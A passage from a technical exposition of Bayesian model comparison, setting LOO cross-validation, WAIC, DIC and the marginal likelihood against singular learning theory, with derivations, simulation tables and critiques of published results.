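Gronau and Wagenmakers also criticize stacking, the method that Vehtari and colleagues recommend for weighting models. Stacking chooses the weights whose combined predictions get the best LOO score. Gronau and Wagenmakers divide a uniform prior on $\theta$ into three models, for values below 0.25, between 0.25 and 0.75, and above 0.75. After 10 successes in 20 trials, the middle model has a posterior probability of 0.99, yet stacking gives it a weight of 0 and each of the others a weight of one half. The two outer models make opposite errors, so their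 equal mixture gives each held-out observation a probability of 0.498, compared with 0.479 from the middle model. Gronau and Wagenmakers acknowledge that stacking was designed for prediction and that its developers did not intend its weights to measure plausibility. LOO ranks the individual models sensibly here, putting the middle one 2.9 nats ahead of either outer one. The example is therefore an argument against reading stacking weights as evidence for a theory, but is little evidence about how well LOO ranks models.

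Their more general objection is harder to answer. The three intervals could equally be three parts of one model. Bayes' theorem gives the same predictions either way, while the predictions of LOO-based methods depend on where the analyst draws the boundaries. The same is true of the two-region posterior above. But consistent predictions can still be poor. In that example, under either description, the posterior gives more weight to the region that predicts worse from 800 to 7,100 observations.

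The two sides agree on most of the mathematics. A researcher who wants to claim that a parameter is exactly zero needs a score whose support for that claim can grow with the sample size, and LOO does not provide one. For someone who only needs predictions, LOO's inconsistency lowers the log predictive score by a fraction of a nat over the whole sample for each unnecessary parameter.

### When every model is wrong

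Gronau and Wagenmakers assume in their examples that one of the candidate models is true. Vehtari and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic and recommend cross-validation mainly for cases where no candidate is true. In those cases, posterior model probabilities still converge on a single false model, the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. Gronau and Wagenmakers reply that Bayes' theorem only compares the candidates with one another and does not require any of them to be true. They add that anyone who rejects probabilities over false models should also reject priors over the parameters of a false model, and LOO needs those priors too.

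The leading term in both expansions is $nL(\theta_0)$, and the candidate with the smallest divergence has the smallest $L(\theta_0)$. If one candidate has a strictly lower best loss, both scores will therefore select it eventually, even if it is far from the truth. As Fong and Holmes note, the marginal likelihood remains a sequential predictive score when no candidate is true. At a finite sample size, it therefore still scores a model's total record of predictions, while LOO estimates how well the model will predict the next observation.

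The scores become unreliable when two wrong models are equally good but give different distributions. Suppose the data are standard normal and the candidates are normal distributions with variance 1 and means of −0.1 and 0.1. By symmetry, neither is better, so which one the Bayes factor favors is a matter of chance. The log Bayes factor has mean 0, but its standard deviation is $0.2\sqrt n$, which is 20 nats at 10,000 observations. With equal prior probabilities, one model will have a posterior probability above 0.99 in about 82% of samples of that size, and in about 98% of samples of a million observations.

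The LOO difference is exactly as large here, because neither candidate has a parameter to estimate. But LOO comes with a standard error computed from the differences for individual observations, and in this example it would also be about 20 nats. An analyst who followed the advice of Vehtari and colleagues would usually conclude that the data do not separate the models. The posterior probabilities do not reflect this uncertainty, because they are calculated on the assumption that one of the two models generated the data. However, Vehtari (2025), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison*, lists very similar predictions, misspecification and small samples as conditions that can affect the standard error's calibration.

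Misspecification can also change how often each method includes an unnecessary parameter. Suppose the data have mean 0 and variance 2, but both models assume a variance of 1, and the larger one also estimates the mean. Watanabe's expansions then imply that LOO selects the larger model in 22% of samples, compared with 16% when the assumed variance is correct. AIC selects it in 32%. At 1,000 observations, the rate for BIC rises from 0.9% to 6%. LOO's rate rises less than AIC's because its correction accounts for the extra variation in the data, while AIC's depends only on the number of parameters.

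When two wrong models fit about equally well, the larger one sometimes predicts better. *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* constructs pairs of misspecified regressions whose likelihood ratio stays bounded as the sample grows. For these pairs, BIC and every other criterion whose penalty per parameter grows without limit will almost certainly choose the model with fewer parameters in large samples, even though the model with more estimated parameters predicts a fresh copy of the data better.

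## How the prior moves each score

If the prior density is positive and finite at the best parameters, the prior does not affect the leading-order penalties $\lambda\log n$ and $\lambda$, only smaller terms. In regular models it shifts the free energy by a fixed amount and has almost no effect on LOO. In singular models, some common priors have zero or infinite density at the best parameters, which changes $\lambda$ and therefore both scores.

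### A fixed shift and a vanishing one

Let $\varphi$ and $\varphi_0$ be two proper priors for the same regular model, both positive at the best parameter $\theta_0$. Watanabe shows that switching from $\varphi_0$ to $\varphi$ changes the free energy by

$$F_n(\varphi)-F_n(\varphi_0)\approx-\log\frac{\varphi(\theta_0)}{\varphi_0(\theta_0)}.$$

The right-hand side does not contain $n$, so the effect neither grows nor disappears with more data. In Fong and Holmes's straight-line simulation, where the true slope was 0.5, the formula predicts that raising the prior variance of the slope from 1 to 10,000 lowers the log marginal likelihood by 4.48 nats. The actual drop was 4.55 nats.

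The effect on prediction is much smaller. Watanabe (2015), in *Bayesian Cross Validation and WAIC for Predictive Prior Design*, proved that in regular models

$$\mathbb{E}[G_n(\varphi)]-\mathbb{E}[G_n(\varphi_0)]\approx\frac{M}{n^2},$$

and that LOO and WAIC change by the same amount. The number $M$ depends on the slope and curvature of $\log(\varphi/\varphi_0)$ at $\theta_0$ and on derivatives of the log likelihood. Even as a total over the sample, the change is only $M/n$.

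By the chain rule, the expected generalization loss is the increase in expected free energy from $n$ to $n+1$ observations. If a change of prior shifts the expected free energy by $c-M/n$, the constant $c$ cancels in the increase, so the expected generalization loss shifts by $M/n-M/(n+1)\approx M/n^2$.

For a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean $\theta$, a normal prior with mean 0 and variance $1/\tau$ gives $M=\frac12\tau^2\theta_0^2-\tau$ relative to a flat prior. If the true mean $\theta_0$ is 0.5 and there are 100 observations, reducing the prior variance from 10,000 to 1 lowers the expected loss by 0.00009 nats per prediction, or 0.009 nats over the whole sample, but lowers the free energy by 4.48 nats. Both scores are lowest when the prior variance equals $\theta_0^2$, and they differ only in how much they change as the prior variance moves away from that value.

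LOO can be used to detect differences of order $1/n^2$ between priors, even though its own value varies between samples by order $n^{-1/2}$, because most of that variation is the same under both priors and cancels in the comparison. But the comparison reflects only the average benefit of a prior. In any one sample, the actual loss $G_n$ changes by order $n^{-3/2}$, and the sign depends on whether the prior pulls the estimate toward the truth or away from it. Watanabe drew 10,000 samples of 25 observations from a normal distribution and compared a flat prior with one that favored low precision. Switching from the flat prior to the other changed the actual loss by −0.0016 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0129. It changed LOO by −0.0019, with a standard deviation of only 0.0010. LOO estimated the average benefit fairly well, but it could not be used to identify the samples in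 which the prior increased the loss.

### Improper priors

Berger and Pericchi showed with a flat prior that the free energy $F_n$ under an improper prior is defined only up to a constant, because multiplying the prior by $c$ shifts $F_n$ by $-\log c$.

This shift cancels in LOO because LOO is a difference between free energies. LOO requires only that every set of $n-1$ observations give a proper posterior. An analyst can therefore use LOO to compare proper and improper priors, while a search by marginal likelihood must be limited to proper priors. This matters because the prior that predicts best is sometimes improper.

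### A normal model with two best priors

Watanabe gives an example in which the two scores prefer different proper priors. The model is a normal distribution with unknown mean $m$ and unknown precision $s$, the reciprocal of the variance. The prior has one hyperparameter, $a>0$:

$$\varphi(m,s\mid a)=\frac a2\sqrt{\frac{s}{2\pi}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac s2(m^2+a)\right).$$

Under this prior, the precision has an exponential distribution with mean $2/a$. If the data are standard normal, the best parameter is $m=0$, $s=1$, where the prior density is proportional to $ae^{-a/2}$. This density is largest at $a=2$, so the value of $a$ that minimizes the free energy tends to 2. The prior mean of the precision then equals its true value of 1.

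For LOO we need the full formula. Integrating over $m$ and $s$ gives, apart from a constant,

$$F_n(a)=-\log a+\frac{n+2}{2}\log\left(\sum_iX_i^2+a-\frac{(\sum_iX_i)^2}{n+1}\right).$$

The term $-\log a$ comes from the prior's normalizing constant, so it cancels in LOO. Watanabe sets the derivative of the remaining terms to zero and reports that the minimizer tends to 4. But the paper's formula has $n+1$ where the integral gives $n+2$. With $n+2$, the limit is 5, which agrees with the general expression for $M$ in Watanabe's 2015 paper. The free energy's minimizer tends to 2 with either factor.

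At $a=5$ the prior mean of the precision is only 0.4, so the prior that LOO selects makes the predictions slightly wider. LOO probably selects it because the log loss is higher for a distribution that is too narrow than for one that is too wide by the same factor. The expected loss at $a=2$ exceeds that at $a=5$ by only $2.25/n^2$, which is 0.0002 nats per prediction at 100 observations. The free energy is 0.58 nats lower at $a=2$ than at $a=5$ at any large sample size.

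### Two regression experiments

Watanabe also compared the scores on a quadratic regression with 20 observations and 200 simulated samples. The prior on the three coefficients $w$ and the noise precision $s$ was proportional to

$$s^{b-1}\exp\left(-0.01s-0.005s\|w\|^2\right),$$

and each score chose $b$ from a grid with steps of 0.5. The value with the lowest average generalization loss was 0.5. The errors in the table are generalization losses minus the lowest loss that any prediction could achieve.

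| Score | Average $b$ chosen | Standard deviation | Average error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LOO | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.117 |
| WAIC | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.116 |
| Free energy | 2.23 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The comparison put the marginal likelihood at a disadvantage. The prior is proper only when $b$ exceeds 1.5, so the lowest value that minimizing the free energy could select was 2, which ruled out 0.5. The formula for the shift in free energy puts the optimum at about $b=2.15$, close to the average choice. If LOO had been restricted to the same proper priors, it would probably have selected 2 in most samples, and the two scores would have nearly agreed. The experiment mainly shows the benefit of allowing improper priors, and even that is uncertain, because the averages differ by 0.008 and each has a standard error of about 0.006. Comparing the errors sample by sample could give a clearer answer, since all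 the scores used the same samples.

Watanabe's 2015 paper includes a fairer test, a linear regression with five predictors and known noise. Each coefficient has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance $1/\tau$, which is proper for every candidate $\tau$ between 0 and 10. The selected $\tau$ averaged 5.0 under LOO and 1.0 under the marginal likelihood.

We can derive both numbers. The true coefficients were all 1, and maximizing the marginal likelihood sets the prior variance to their average square, which gives $\tau=1$. LOO also depends on how precisely the data determine each combination of coefficients. The predictors were independent with mean 1 and variance 1, so the data contain six times as much information about the sum of the coefficients as about any contrast between them. A large $\tau$ shrinks all the coefficients toward zero. This improves the estimates of the contrasts, whose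 true values are all zero, and does little harm to the estimate of the sum, which the data determine well. Minimizing $M$ gives $\tau=5$.

The two preferences differ greatly in strength. The marginal likelihood favors $\tau=1$ over $\tau=5$ by 6.0 nats, a Bayes factor of about 400. With 100 observations, the expected loss favors $\tau=5$ by only about 7 millionths of a nat per prediction. LOO's choice of $\tau$ also varied between samples, with a standard deviation of 1.9, while the marginal likelihood chose 1.0 every time. An analyst who read the Bayes factor as a warning about predictions would be badly misled, but using the prior it favors would do almost no harm to those predictions.

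### Priors that change the learning coefficient

The formula for the shift in free energy fails if $\varphi(\theta_0)$ is zero or infinite, because the logarithm is then infinite. In that case the shift grows with $n$. The law about black ravens is a one-parameter example, since the learning coefficient there was the beta prior's parameter $b$.

Priors that vanish or become infinite at some parameters matter more in singular models, where a simple distribution corresponds to a whole set of parameters and the prior can easily do either on part of that set. In the formula for the learning coefficient, $\lambda=\min(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$, any power of $u_j$ in the prior adds its exponent to $h_j$. For this reason, *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (2010) defines the learning coefficient of a function with respect to a given prior and region.

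Take the product model, with mean $ab$ and a true mean of 0, and replace the uniform prior on $[-1,1]^2$ by the density $|ab|$. The zeta function becomes

$$\zeta(z)=2^{-z}\left(\int_{-1}^1|a|^{2z+1}\,da\right)^2=\frac{2^{-z}}{(z+1)^2}.$$

Its pole is at $-1$ instead of $-\frac12$, so $\lambda$ rises from $\frac12$ to 1. More generally, a density proportional to $|ab|^r$ with $r>-1$ gives $\lambda=(r+1)/2$. The table shows the exact penalties, relative to the normal distribution with the true mean, for 1,000 observations whose sample mean equals the true mean.

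| Prior density proportional to | $\lambda$ at true mean 0 | Penalty at mean 0 (nats) | Penalty at mean 0.5 (nats) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $\lvert ab\rvert^{-1/2}$ | 1/4 | 0.69 | 4.63 |
| constant | 1/2 | 1.82 | 3.59 |
| $\lvert ab\rvert$ | 1 | 4.30 | 2.90 |

When the true mean is 0.5, all three priors are positive and finite at the best parameters, so $\lambda$ is $\frac12$ in every row and the differences in the last column stay the same as the sample grows. When the true mean is 0, the differences increase with $\log n$.

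The leading term of the expected excess loss at mean 0 also changes, from $0.25/n$ in the first row to $1/n$ in the last. The prior now changes the generalization loss at order $1/n$ instead of $1/n^2$, and LOO changes with it. A prior that avoids the cross makes a true mean of 0 easier to identify from the evidence, because the penalty for the unnecessary parameters is larger, but it makes the product model's predictions worse when the mean is 0.

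Two priors that are positive and finite on the cross give the same $\lambda$. Watanabe's $1/n^2$ result does not cover this case, because its proof requires a regular model. In the product model, switching from uniform to standard normal priors changes the expected loss at order $1/(n(\log n)^2)$, which in large samples is larger than $1/n^2$ but small compared with $\lambda/n$.

### Jeffreys' prior

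Jeffreys' prior is a standard default because it does not depend on how the analyst parametrizes the model. Its density is proportional to $\sqrt{\det I(\theta)}$, where $I(\theta)$ is the Fisher information matrix. If moving the parameters in some direction leaves the distribution unchanged to first order, this matrix has a zero eigenvalue, so its determinant and the prior density are both zero. In a neural network, this happens at exactly the parameters where a network with fewer hidden units could produce the same distribution.

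Watanabe proved in *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities* that when the true distribution is realizable, $\lambda$ is at least $\frac d2$ under Jeffreys' prior. For networks with one hidden layer, $\lambda$ is exactly $\frac d2$, with multiplicity 1.

The prior changes $\lambda$ in a network with one hidden unit and two weights, where the mean of $Y$ is $a\tanh(bx)$. For small $b$ this mean is about $abx$, so if the true function is zero, the excess loss near the origin is proportional to $a^2b^2$, as in the product model. A constant prior gives $\lambda=\frac12$. Expanding the Fisher determinant shows that the density of Jeffreys' prior near the origin is proportional to $|a||b|^3$. The ratio $(h+1)/(2k)$ is then $(1+1)/2=1$ for $a$ and $(3+1)/2=2$ for $b$, so $\lambda$ is the smaller value, 1, which is half the number of weights.

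BIC's penalty is therefore correct for these networks if the prior is Jeffreys', and too large if the prior is positive everywhere. How well BIC approximates the marginal likelihood in a singular model depends on the prior, although BIC's formula does not contain one. Watanabe concludes that Jeffreys' prior is useful for model selection but not for generalization. In the small network, Jeffreys' prior doubles the leading term of the excess loss, from $0.5/n$ to $1/n$, when the true function is zero.

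Some singular models have no Jeffreys' prior. In the product model, the Fisher determinant is zero at every point, so the formula gives no prior, and the density $|ab|$ used above is not Jeffreys' prior for that model. The determinant is also zero everywhere in matrix factorization and in any other model with a redundant direction at every point.

### Surplus components in a mixture

Mixture models give the most common practical example of a prior that changes $\lambda$. The usual prior on the component weights $w_1,\dots,w_K$ is a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, with density proportional to $\prod_kw_k^{\eta-1}$. The prior is uniform if $\eta=1$. As a weight approaches zero, the density goes to infinity if $\eta<1$ and to zero if $\eta>1$.

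A model with more components than the true distribution can reproduce that distribution by giving the surplus components no weight, or by making several components identical and sharing the weight between them. Rousseau and Mengersen proved in 2011 that, under conditions on the component densities, $\eta$ determines which happens. Let $r$ be the number of free parameters in each component. As *A survey on Bayesian inference for Gaussian mixture model* (2021) states the theorem, the weights of the surplus components shrink to zero at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ if $\eta<r/2$, while two or more components tend to merge and keep substantial weights if $\eta>r/2$. Rousseau and Mengersen left the case $\eta=r/2$ open and conjectured that the posterior has no stable limit there.

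The threshold follows from the prior-mass calculation that gave $\lambda=\frac34$ for two normal components fitted to standard normal data, now with general $\eta$ and $r$. Emptying the surplus component has a prior mass of order $\varepsilon^{\eta/2}$, because its weight must be at most of order $\varepsilon^{1/2}$. Merging has a mass of order $\varepsilon^{r/4}$, one factor of $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ for each parameter in which the components could differ. Either way, the parameters of the true component contribute $\varepsilon^{r/2}$. The larger mass dominates, so

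$$\lambda=\frac r2+\min\left(\frac\eta2,\frac r4\right),$$

and the switch occurs at $\eta=r/2$.

Yamazaki (2012), in *Asymptotic Accuracy of Bayes Estimation for Latent Variables with Redundancy*, gives the exact result for a mixture of two binomial distributions, where $r=1$. The coefficient is $(1+\eta)/2$ for $\eta\le\frac12$ and $\frac34$ for $\eta>\frac12$. The multiplicity is 2 at $\eta=\frac12$ and 1 elsewhere. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Generalization Error in Multinomial Mixtures* (2022) derives the coefficient and multiplicity for two multinomial components.

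When $\eta$ is small, a surplus component is barely penalized. The one-component binomial model has $\lambda=\frac12$, and with $\eta=0.1$ the second component adds only 0.05 to it. At 1,000 observations, the leading term of the Bayes factor in favor of one component is then $1000^{0.05}$, or 1.4. With $\eta=1$ it is $1000^{0.25}=5.6$, while BIC gives 1,000 because the larger model has two more parameters. The extra predictive loss is about $0.05/n$ when the component empties and $0.25/n$ when it merges. A small $\eta$ is therefore the better choice for an analyst who wants good predictions from a deliberately large mixture.

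If the truth has two distinct components with equal weights, $\lambda$ no longer depends on $\eta$ and the formula for regular models applies. Reducing $\eta$ from 1 to 0.1 then raises the free energy by 1.7 nats at every large sample size, because the prior puts less density on equal weights. The effect on expected predictive loss is of order $1/n^2$.

With a small $\eta$, neither score gives strong evidence against a model with too many components. *Overfitting Bayesian Mixture Models with an Unknown Number of Components* (2015) uses the theorem differently, by fitting one large mixture and counting the components that still have observations assigned to them. This works only if the surplus components are empty. At ordinary sample sizes, their weights may be small but not negligible, which makes them hard to distinguish from rare but real components. The paper therefore looks for stricter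 limits on $\eta$ than the theorem requires.

*Model Selection for Mixture Models* (2018) suggests $\eta=\frac12$ as a practical choice and notes that $\eta$ can still affect the results in finite samples. But for components with a single parameter, $\frac12$ is the threshold, which the theorem doesn't cover. A uniform prior on the weights makes surplus components merge in a mixture of one-dimensional normals with known variance ($r=1$), but makes them empty in ten dimensions with a known covariance matrix ($r=10$).

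The analogous result for Dirichlet process mixtures, which have no fixed limit on the number of components, needs no threshold. *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures* (2026) shows that surplus weight vanishes at nearly the rate $n^{-1/2}$ for any value of the prior's concentration parameter. The Dirichlet process is the limit of symmetric Dirichlet priors whose $\eta$ is the concentration parameter divided by the number of components, so $\eta$ falls below $r/2$ as the number of components grows, whatever the concentration parameter is.

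## Estimating predictive loss: cross-validation and WAIC

Computing LOO exactly requires fitting the model once for every observation, but a single fit is usually enough to estimate both LOO and the generalization loss. In practice the fit consists of posterior draws, which are parameter values $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_S$ sampled from the posterior.

### Why the training loss is too low

The obvious estimate is the training loss, which scores the fitted model on the data that produced it:

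$$T_n=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log p(X_i\mid X^n).$$

This is too optimistic because the posterior has already used $X_i$. Removing $X_i$ from the posterior means dividing by its likelihood, and Bayes' theorem then gives

$$p(X_i\mid X^n\setminus X_i)=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[1/p(X_i\mid\theta)\right]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ is an average over the full posterior. The training loss uses the ordinary average of $p(X_i\mid\theta)$, while LOO uses the harmonic mean of the same numbers. A harmonic mean never exceeds the ordinary average, so the training loss never exceeds LOO in any sample. They are equal only if every parameter value in the posterior gives each observation the same probability.

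AIC adds $d/n$ to the training loss, which is the right correction on average if the model is regular and contains the true distribution. In a singular model, this correction can be wrong. For the product model with true mean 0, the gap between training loss and generalization loss approaches $1/n$, but AIC adds $2/n$ because the model has two parameters. Replacing the parameter count with the dimension of the set of distributions would fix this case, but not the 8 by 8 matrix factorization with fitted rank 6. Using that dimension, which is 60, AIC estimated an excess loss of 0.150, while the true value was 0.117. The estimate matches the excess loss of a regular model with 60 parameters at 200 observations.

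### Building WAIC from posterior draws

WAIC, the widely applicable information criterion, replaces the parameter count with a quantity measured from the posterior. Let $m$ and $v$ be the posterior mean and variance of $\log p(X_i\mid\theta)$ for one observation. If this log likelihood varies little across the posterior, then

$$\log\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(X_i\mid\theta)]\approx m+\tfrac12v,\qquad-\log\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\frac1{p(X_i\mid\theta)}\right]\approx m-\tfrac12v.$$

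The first expression is the log probability that enters the training loss, and the second is the one that enters LOO. They differ by $v$. Adding up these variances gives the functional variance, and WAIC is the training loss plus its average:

$$V_n=\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p(X_i\mid\theta)],\qquad W_n=T_n+\frac{V_n}{n}.$$

The calculation needs only a table of the probability of each observation under each draw. Here is an invented example with three observations and four draws.

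| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Average | Minus log of average | Variance of logs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $X_1$ | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.204 | 0.081 |
| $X_2$ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.609 | 0 |
| $X_3$ | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.303 | 0.440 |

Averaging across a row gives the posterior predictive probability of that observation. The mean of the negative logs of these three averages is the training loss, 1.705. The last column is the sample variance of the logs of the four probabilities in each row, with divisor $S-1=3$. The functional variance is the sum of that column, 0.522, so WAIC is $1.705+0.522/3=1.879$. The second observation adds nothing to the correction because all four draws give it the same probability.

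The harmonic means of the same rows give a LOO estimate of 1.832. Most of the difference from WAIC comes from having so few draws. Dividing by 4 instead of 3 in the variances would lower WAIC to 1.836, but this choice makes no practical difference with thousands of draws.

### When WAIC and LOO agree

Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, proved that the two scores agree closely in large samples, even if the model is singular:

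$$C_n=W_n+O_p\!\left(\frac1{n^2}\right).$$

The remainder is typically of order $1/n^2$ in individual samples, not just on average. Models differ in excess loss by order $1/n$, so the remainder rarely affects a choice between them. The proof extends the expansion above to higher order. The third-order terms of WAIC and LOO also match, and the two first differ in a fourth-order term, which measures how heavy the tails of the log likelihoods are under the posterior.

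The theorem requires independent observations and essentially the same conditions as the free-energy theorem, including the variance condition, so it does not apply to cases like the normal distribution whose mean lies on a circle. It also assumes the exact posterior, so the computed scores can differ if the sampler explores the posterior badly.

Watanabe (2022) compared the estimates for the rank-6 matrix factorization on 200 simulated samples. He subtracted the true distribution's loss on the same sample from each estimate to remove noise common to all the estimates. The last column gives the root square error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true excess loss in the same sample.

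| | Average | Standard deviation | Root square error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True excess loss | 0.117 | 0.025 | |
| LOO | 0.118 | 0.024 | 0.049 |
| WAIC | 0.118 | 0.024 | 0.049 |
| AIC | 0.150 | 0.028 | 0.062 |
| DIC | −1.262 | 0.505 | 1.469 |

The theoretical average for the first three rows is $\lambda/n=24/200=0.12$. At the correct rank of 2, AIC did as well as LOO and WAIC.

In a similar experiment, Watanabe's 2010 paper fitted a neural network with three hidden units to data from a network with one, using 100 samples of 200 observations each. The average excess loss was 0.026. LOO estimated it at 0.030 and WAIC at 0.028, and the correlation between the two across samples was 0.996. Adding $18/200$ to the training loss, for the network's 18 parameters, would have given an estimate of 0.039.

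### The singular fluctuation

The singular fluctuation $\nu$ is half the expected functional variance in large samples. It appears in the average training loss but not in the average generalization loss:

$$\mathbb{E}[T_n]\approx L(\theta_0)+\frac{\lambda-2\nu}{n},\qquad\mathbb{E}[G_n]\approx L(\theta_0)+\frac{\lambda}{n}.$$

$\nu$ therefore controls the gap between training and generalization, as *Dead Directions* (2026) explains. If the model is regular and contains the truth, $\nu$ and $\lambda$ both equal $\frac d2$. In Watanabe's neural network, $\lambda$ was about 5.6 and $\nu$ about 7.9, whereas both would be 9 in a regular model with 18 parameters.

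The singular fluctuation can differ from $\frac d2$ in regular models too. If the data have variance 2 but the model assumes a variance of 1 and estimates only the mean, $\lambda$ is still $\frac12$ but $\nu$ is 1. The functional variance is then about 2, so WAIC applies twice AIC's correction without requiring the analyst to specify that the assumed variance is wrong. No general formula for $\nu$ exists in singular models, but WAIC can be computed without one.

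*Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence* (Martyn Plummer, 2025) shows that the variance of an observation's log likelihood measures how much the posterior changes when that observation's weight changes slightly. The functional variance is the sum of these variances, so it measures the total influence of the observations. In a regression on 2,835 abalone, a shellfish, one animal accounted for nearly half the total. Its recorded height was more than twice its length, almost certainly a data error. Examining the separate terms of WAIC's correction can reveal such problems, which are not visible in the total alone.

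In *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, Sean Plummer (2026) proposes interpreting the singular fluctuation $\nu$ as a specific heat. Specific heat measures how much a system's energy changes with temperature, and it is proportional to the variance of the energy at a fixed temperature. Plummer treats the total negative log likelihood as the energy. Raising the likelihood to a power $\beta$ before forming the posterior corresponds to changing the temperature, and a smaller $\beta$ means a higher temperature. In this interpretation, $\nu$ corresponds to specific heat because it measures how much the log likelihood fluctuates across the posterior.

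The analogy is helpful, but the exact identity Plummer states is wrong in general. It equates $\nu$, the sum of the variances of each observation's log likelihood, with specific heat, which corresponds to the variance of the summed log likelihood. These are equal only if the covariances between observations add up to zero. In the table of three observations, the sum of the variances is 0.52 and the variance of the sum is 0.19. In a regular model that contains the truth, they approach $d$ and $\frac d2$ respectively. Watanabe's estimates for the neural network imply 15.8 and 9.2. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) makes a more cautious claim, that $\nu$ reflects the leading contribution of log-likelihood fluctuations to the curvature of the free energy.

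Plummer's experiments estimate $\nu$ from the separate variances, so the faulty identity does not affect them. In a two-component normal mixture, both the estimate and the posterior variance of the share of observations assigned to one component fell smoothly as $\beta$ rose from 0.25 to 2. In reduced-rank regression, the estimate fell together with the variance of a measure of the fitted rank. These results support the idea that $\nu$ reflects posterior uncertainty that matters for predictions. But the fitted mixture had the correct number of components and the fitted regression had the correct rank, so the experiments provide little evidence about overfitted models.

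### Why DIC fails

The deviance information criterion (DIC), which David Spiegelhalter and colleagues introduced in 2002, relies on a single parameter value, usually the posterior mean $\bar\theta$. Its correction is

$$2\left(\mathbb{E}_\theta[L_n(\theta)]-L_n(\bar\theta)\right),$$

twice the amount by which the average loss of the posterior draws exceeds the loss at their mean. In a regular model, the posterior is a small cloud around one good parameter, its mean fits better than a typical draw, and the correction is about $d/n$.

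In a singular model, averaging good parameter values can produce a bad one. Take the product model with a true mean of 0.5 and uniform priors on $[-1,1]$. The best parameters lie on the two branches of the hyperbola $ab=0.5$, one with both values positive and one with both negative. The posterior gives the branches equal probability, so the posterior mean is $(0,0)$, which predicts a mean of 0 and has an excess loss of 0.125. The DIC correction is therefore about −0.25 per observation at every large sample size, when it should be about $1/n$. With 1,000 observations, the DIC estimate of the effective number of parameters would be roughly −250.

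The answer also depends on the sampler. If it never leaves the positive branch, the average draw is about $(0.72,0.72)$, whose product is 0.52. The error is then much smaller, but it does not vanish as $n$ grows. WAIC is the same in both cases because it uses only the probabilities of the observations, which are identical on the two branches.

The same thing happens in the matrix factorization, where $(A,B)$ and $(-A,-B)$ give the same product. DIC was wrong even at the correct rank, averaging −5.49 with a standard deviation of 11.4. The spread is probably large because the distance the sampler moved along the redundant directions varied between runs. In the neural network, DIC averaged −35.1.

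A later version of DIC avoids the posterior mean by using twice the variance of the summed log likelihood as its penalty. This cannot be negative, but it still differs from the functional variance. For the neural network it gave 0.042, where the true excess loss was 0.026. Even in regular models, the two penalties respond differently to the prior. Martyn Plummer analyzed 235 heart transplants and moved the prior mean of one parameter steadily away from the value the data favored. WAIC's penalty fell from 10.6 to 9.2, while the variance-based DIC penalty rose from 20.3 to 27.0. He suggests using the ratio of the two penalties to detect conflict between the prior and the data.

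### LOO and the true loss move in opposite directions

LOO and WAIC are right on average, but their errors have an awkward property. Watanabe's 2010 paper proves that

$$\bigl(G_n-L(\theta_0)\bigr)+\bigl(C_n-L_n(\theta_0)\bigr)=\frac{2\lambda}n+o_p\!\left(\frac1n\right).$$

The first bracket is the true excess loss, and the second is LOO's estimate of it. Each averages $\lambda/n$, but their sum is nearly constant from sample to sample. When the fitted model predicts worse than usual, LOO's estimate of its excess loss is therefore lower than usual. In the neural network experiment, the correlation between the two was −0.85.

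In the matrix factorization results, the standard deviations of the true excess loss and of LOO's estimate were 0.025 and 0.024. If the two were independent, the root mean square error would be about 0.035. It was actually 0.049, the sum of the standard deviations, as we would expect if the two were perfectly negatively correlated. Always estimating 0.12, which requires knowing $\lambda$, would have given an error of only 0.025.

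Watanabe writes that nobody has yet given an intuitive explanation of the general result, but the simplest regular case is easy to follow. Suppose a model estimates an unknown mean, and the estimate misses the true value by $z$ standard errors. Predictions of new data then have an excess loss of $z^2/(2n)$. But the estimate fits the sample better than the true value does, by the same $z^2/(2n)$, because it was fitted to that sample. LOO corrects for the average size of this advantage but not for its size in the particular sample, so its estimate of the excess loss is $(1-\frac12z^2)/n$. The actual excess loss and LOO's estimate of it add up to $1/n$, which is $2\lambda/n$.

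This affects model selection when several candidate models contain the true distribution. LOO includes an unnecessary parameter when $z^2>2$, and these are the samples in which the parameter does the most harm. It raises the predictive loss by an average of $1.8/n$ in these samples, compared with $0.5/n$ over all samples. If one model fits substantially better than another, the opposing errors matter little compared with the difference in $L(\theta_0)$.

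### Adjusted cross-validation

Watanabe proposed adjusted cross-validation in 2022 to reduce this problem. Split the sample into two parts of sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$. Compute LOO within the first part, and call it $C_{n_1}$. Then fit the model to the whole first part and compute its average loss on the second, $H_{n_2}$. The score is the weighted average

$$A_n=\frac{n_1}nC_{n_1}+\frac{n_2}nH_{n_2}.$$

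If the model fitted to the first part is unusually bad, $C_{n_1}$ tends to be too low, but $H_{n_2}$ tends to be high because it is computed by testing that fit on fresh data, so the two effects offset each other. $A_n$ estimates the loss after only $n_1$ observations, so Watanabe multiplied its excess by $n_1/n$ to make it comparable with the full-sample loss.

With two halves of 100 observations, the root square error fell from 0.049 under LOO to 0.039 at rank 6, and from 0.037 to 0.031 at rank 2. Using only the second half as a test set was worse than LOO, with errors of 0.053 at rank 6 and 0.043 at rank 2. Watanabe proved that an equal split halves the variance of the estimate in regular models, but whether the gain holds in singular models in general is an open problem.

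In a regular model that contains the true distribution, Watanabe's expansions imply that the adjusted estimate still has a correlation of −0.71 with the loss of the model fitted to all the data. Its root mean square error should then be $\sqrt{5/8}=0.79$ times that of LOO. The simulated ratio at rank 6 was 0.80.

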